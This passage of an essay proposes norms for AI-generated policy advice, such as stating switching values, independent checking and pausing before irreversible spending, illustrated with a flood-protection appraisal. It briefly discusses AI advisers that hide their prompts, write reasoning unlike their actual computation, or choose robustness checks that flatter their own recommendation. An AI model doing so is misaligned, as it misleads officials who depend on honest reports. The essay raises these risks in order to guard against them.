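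The 2023 edition of the European Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox has a chapter on uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for officials who write impact assessments.

### Rules for AI

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, policymakers should choose the model and data deliberately instead of accepting a provider's defaults, check the output against original sources, and name a person responsible for each decision. They should also look for groups that the model under-represents and disclose how they used the model, giving more detail when it contributed to the substance of a policy than when it only tidied the language.

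An official who applied these principles would catch an invented statistic, but probably not the problem with the sample answer. The official could trace the 2 percent growth forecast to a respectable source, satisfy the principle of rigour, and still not learn that the forecast decided the verdict. The principles don't include sensitivity analysis. Control over defaults is the most relevant of the five, because a discount rate is often a default that nobody chose for the specific case.

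Anthropic set a broader rule in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The risk of being mistaken applies directly to disputed forecasts, since an agent with good values can still do harm if it is wrong about growth or damage.

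OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, says they should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. This is a good test for which uncertainties to mention, because uncertainty about a deciding assumption should affect the user's choice. However, a model could follow the rule by adding "long-term forecasts are uncertain" to the sample answer, which would not help the official much. A useful warning has to identify the deciding forecast and give its switching value.

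### Seven norms and how to test them

The table lists seven norms for AI advice and action. Most of their sources do not apply them to AI, since officials and researchers developed the older norms for human analysts.

| Norm | Failure it guards against | How to check it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the deciding assumptions and their switching values | Readers can't tell what decided the advice | Rerun the calculation just above and below each value | British and American official guidance |
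| Mark each assumption as empirical, ethical or mixed, and give its source | A moral choice passes for a measurement, or the reverse | Ask a second person to label the assumptions independently | Labels from philosophy, sources from official practice |
| Vary inputs together and include other model structures | A reversal takes two changes at once | Search random combinations for reversals that the answer omits | Research on sensitivity analysis |
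| Disclose prompts and rejected analyses | Somebody requested the result, or selected it afterwards | Compare the answer with a log that the agent can't edit | Partly CRAFT, mostly inferred from the 2026 experiments |
| Have a separate system check the work | An analyst misses or excuses its own errors | Plant errors and count how many the checker finds | British official practice |
| Require more robustness as stakes and irreversibility rise | A fragile result justifies a large, permanent step | Set the standard before anyone sees the result | Official guidance and the argument from inductive risk |
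| Pause or take a reversible step if the verdict changes within the defensible range | An agent acts on one disputed number | Test the agent in simulations that contain such a number | Decision theory, inferred for AI agents |

Switching values are easy to check when the AI has done its calculation in code, but harder when a chatbot answers without calculating, because it can produce a plausible switching value that had nothing to do with its advice. In their work on the conceptual multiverse, Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out often doesn't match the computation behind its answer.

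A tester can get round this by changing the assumption in the question. If the chatbot gives 1.54 percent as the switching value for growth, the tester can ask again with growth at 1.4 percent and then at 1.7 percent to see whether the advice changes. The tester should repeat each version several times because, as Fourie and colleagues explain, the same input can produce different outputs.

Switching values are less useful for very large programmes. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) points out that some policies aim to change the conditions on which forecasts are based. If a plan to rebuild a country's energy system would itself change economic growth, the analyst needs a model structure in which growth depends on the plan, rather than a test that varies growth while the plan stays fixed.

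An agent might not disclose its own prompt. In Bertran's experiment, many reports written under secret instructions passed the audit. The organisation deploying the agent therefore has to keep a log of the prompts and every analysis the agent ran, including those it didn't report. If the prompts are commercially sensitive, an auditor could read them in confidence. Fourie and colleagues set a partial example by disclosing that a language model helped them gather sources and drafted their summary table, but they didn't include the prompts in their statement.

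The Government Analysis Function requires the analyst and the checker to be different people, even in a quick or simple analysis where one person may combine some roles. For AI, checking the work in a new conversation with the same model seems too weak a separation, because the model may have the same blind spots. A model from another developer is better, and for important decisions a human expert should also check the assumptions.

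Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero trains analysts in quality assurance using a model with deliberately planted faults. An organisation could test an AI checker the same way. Some of the faults should be plain errors, such as a doubled damage estimate, and others should be defensible but decisive choices that the report doesn't mention. A checker that finds only the plain errors would have approved the sample answer.

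A language model also has far more users than an ordinary government model. If fifty departments ask the same system for advice and it assumes 2 percent growth by default, one doubtful forecast affects fifty decisions, and the departments may take their agreement as confirmation of the forecast. The AQuA Book recommends that the main users of a shared model form a steering group. Developers could at least publish the defaults their systems use for common inputs such as growth and discount rates.

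### When should an agent wait?

The rule about pausing needs a limit, because doing nothing can be irreversible too, as with emissions that nobody can later remove.

Suppose an agent is ready to spend the £60 million, but there is a 20 percent chance that a month of further checks would show the benefit to be only £30 million. Stopping the project would then save £30 million, so the checks are worth 0.2 × 30 = £6 million on average. The agent should wait if a month's delay costs less than that, and go ahead if it costs more.

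The 20 percent chance of a reversal is also an assumption, but it has a switching value too. If the delay costs £1 million, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 in 30. The agent and its supervisor can agree that it is above 1 in 30 without agreeing on the exact probability.

HM Treasury recommends a related method, real options analysis, for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. Analysts using it consider whether a design can allow for later changes, for example by making foundations strong enough to support a higher flood wall. The Treasury warns that the probabilities this method needs can make its results look more accurate than they are.

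When an agent pauses to ask for approval, the request should include the disputed assumption, its switching value, and what would be lost by waiting. A supervisor who sees only "Spend £60 million on flood protection?" is no more likely to spot the growth forecast than the official was.

### Showing readers the choices

Ye and colleagues built the conceptual multiverse, an interface that shows users the choices behind an answer. For each question, a language model writes a tree of decisions. For example, if the question is whether we should fear death, one decision is whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. Each path through the tree ends in an answer. Users can choose options one at a time and watch the remaining answers narrow, or start from an answer and trace the choices that led to it.

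A checking agent then tests the tree for six properties. For example, it looks for missing reasonable options and for options that commit the user to something unstated. A repair agent rewrites whatever fails. The researchers developed the checks for philosophy, AI alignment and poetry with one expert in each field, and the checks matched the expert's verdict in 91 percent of new test cases. But every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if that model tends to overlook an option, the tree could lack it and the checking agent could fail to notice.

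Fifteen students tried the interface, five in each field. The philosophy students first developed a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored the multiverse for up to 20 minutes and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, one reorganised the essay around different readings of the question, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one only added open questions.

In the alignment group, students decided how an AI assistant should handle a controversial request, first by ranking four ready-made answers and then by using the multiverse. Two changed their ideal answer, and the other three kept theirs but added reasons, offers of help or new considerations. One student noticed that a single flawed assumption near the top of the tree had made every answer below it mediocre or unacceptable, which would be hard to discover from a list of finished answers.

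The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the interface caused the revisions. Everyone used it second, so some students may have changed their minds because they spent longer on the question. Some also disliked it. One philosophy student called it "overwhelming", and another worried about handing the inquiry over to the structure. A poetry student felt cluttered by the material and learned nothing from it.

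Confidence rose for three of the five alignment students and fell for two, one of whom said that greater clarity had made them less confident. The drops needn't count against the interface, because a reader who discovers that an answer depends on a disputed choice probably should become less confident.

Nobody in the study used the multiverse for a policy decision, and its size would make that difficult. The philosophy trees averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers, and the alignment trees averaged 173 and 394. But policy questions often have only a few possible recommendations, so a system could merge the branches that lead to the same recommendation and show only the choices that change it. For the £60 million measure, the first choice would be whether the damage grows with the economy, because under one answer to that question no other choice matters.

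### The sample answer, rewritten

An answer that follows the norms might look like this:

> I recommend funding the measure, subject to a check on whether the damage it prevents will grow as the economy does. On central assumptions, that damage is worth about £93 million today, compared with a cost of £60 million. The damage estimate of £1,000 million assumes no such growth. If the damage will grow, the measure is worth its cost throughout the ranges below. If it won't, any one of four changes would reverse the advice. The first is ethical, a time preference above 0.94 percent a year. Time preference is how much less welfare counts just because it comes later. The calculation uses 0.5 percent, and published values run from 0 to 1.5. The second is empirical, growth above 1.85 percent a year. The calculation uses 1.5 percent, and the plausible range is 1 to 1.75. The third is mixed, growth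 above 1.54 percent if η is 1.5 instead of 1.25. A higher η gives less weight to losses that fall on richer people, and its plausible range is 1 to 1.5. The fourth is empirical, damage below £645 million, and an engineer should review this estimate. The central values for time preference, growth and η come from the Treasury's 2026 review. Design work can start now, because the government can still cancel it, but the construction contract should wait for the check.

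The recommendation changed because the new answer uses the values that Freeman and Groom recommended in their review, with lower growth and a lower η than the first answer, and not because of the norms. An AI that followed every norm but kept the original values would advise against the measure and report that growth below 1.54 percent would reverse its advice. Someone who received both answers could see that they differ mainly in their assumptions about growth and η, and could look into those instead of wondering which AI cares more about the future.

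The rewritten answer also gives the official a practical next step, which is to find out whether people are likely to build more houses behind the flood wall. A planner can do that fairly quickly, whereas economists may argue about pure time preference for many decades.

### Objections

**These norms could paralyse decision-makers.** When the American budget office adopted its 2003 circular, critics objected to its requirement for formal probabilistic analysis of rules with effects above $1 billion a year. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* says the need to act should at some point come first, especially when lives are at stake. This is right, which is why the rule about waiting weighs the value of further checks against the harm from delay. Many decisions need no pause because no defensible assumption would change the verdict, and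 the AI could say so in a sentence.

**Opponents of a policy already use doubt as a tactic, and official rules can help them.** The White House's order on science restricts "overly precautionary" assumptions but has no equivalent restriction on overly optimistic ones. Clark's guidance of the same month used uncertainty as a reason to leave climate harm out of the total. Switching values make this tactic harder to use if they apply in both directions. A critic then needs a defensible case for a figure below £645 million, as well as evidence that £1,000 million might be wrong.

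Reactions to the conceptual multiverse show that so much information could overwhelm readers, and the rewritten answer is several times as long as the original. The first two paragraphs would be enough for a reader in a hurry, with the rest a click away. Listing every input with equal emphasis would be worse than either version, because it would hide the few assumptions that matter among dozens that don't.

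**Checking takes time and money**, which is a good reason to match the effort to the decision, as both British guides require. This is a weaker objection to checking AI analysis than human analysis, since agents like Gao and Xiao's can run such checks quickly and cheaply. The more serious constraint is the time of people who can judge whether a range or a model structure is defensible. Cheaper computing doesn't make their expertise cheaper, so it should go to the decisions with the highest stakes.

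**An adviser can also choose robustness checks that favour its recommendation.** This is the hardest objection to answer. With η at 1.25, an adviser who wanted the measure to look safe could leave time preference off the list, or cap its range at 0.9 percent, and then truthfully report that nothing it tested reverses the recommendation. Fixing the ranges before running the model helps, as does using a checker from another developer. The deploying organisation could also let opponents of the recommendation nominate assumptions for testing, and publish any it refuses to test, with its reasons. But someone still has to decide which nominations are defensible, and an AI system shouldn't make that decision alone when its own recommendation is at stake.
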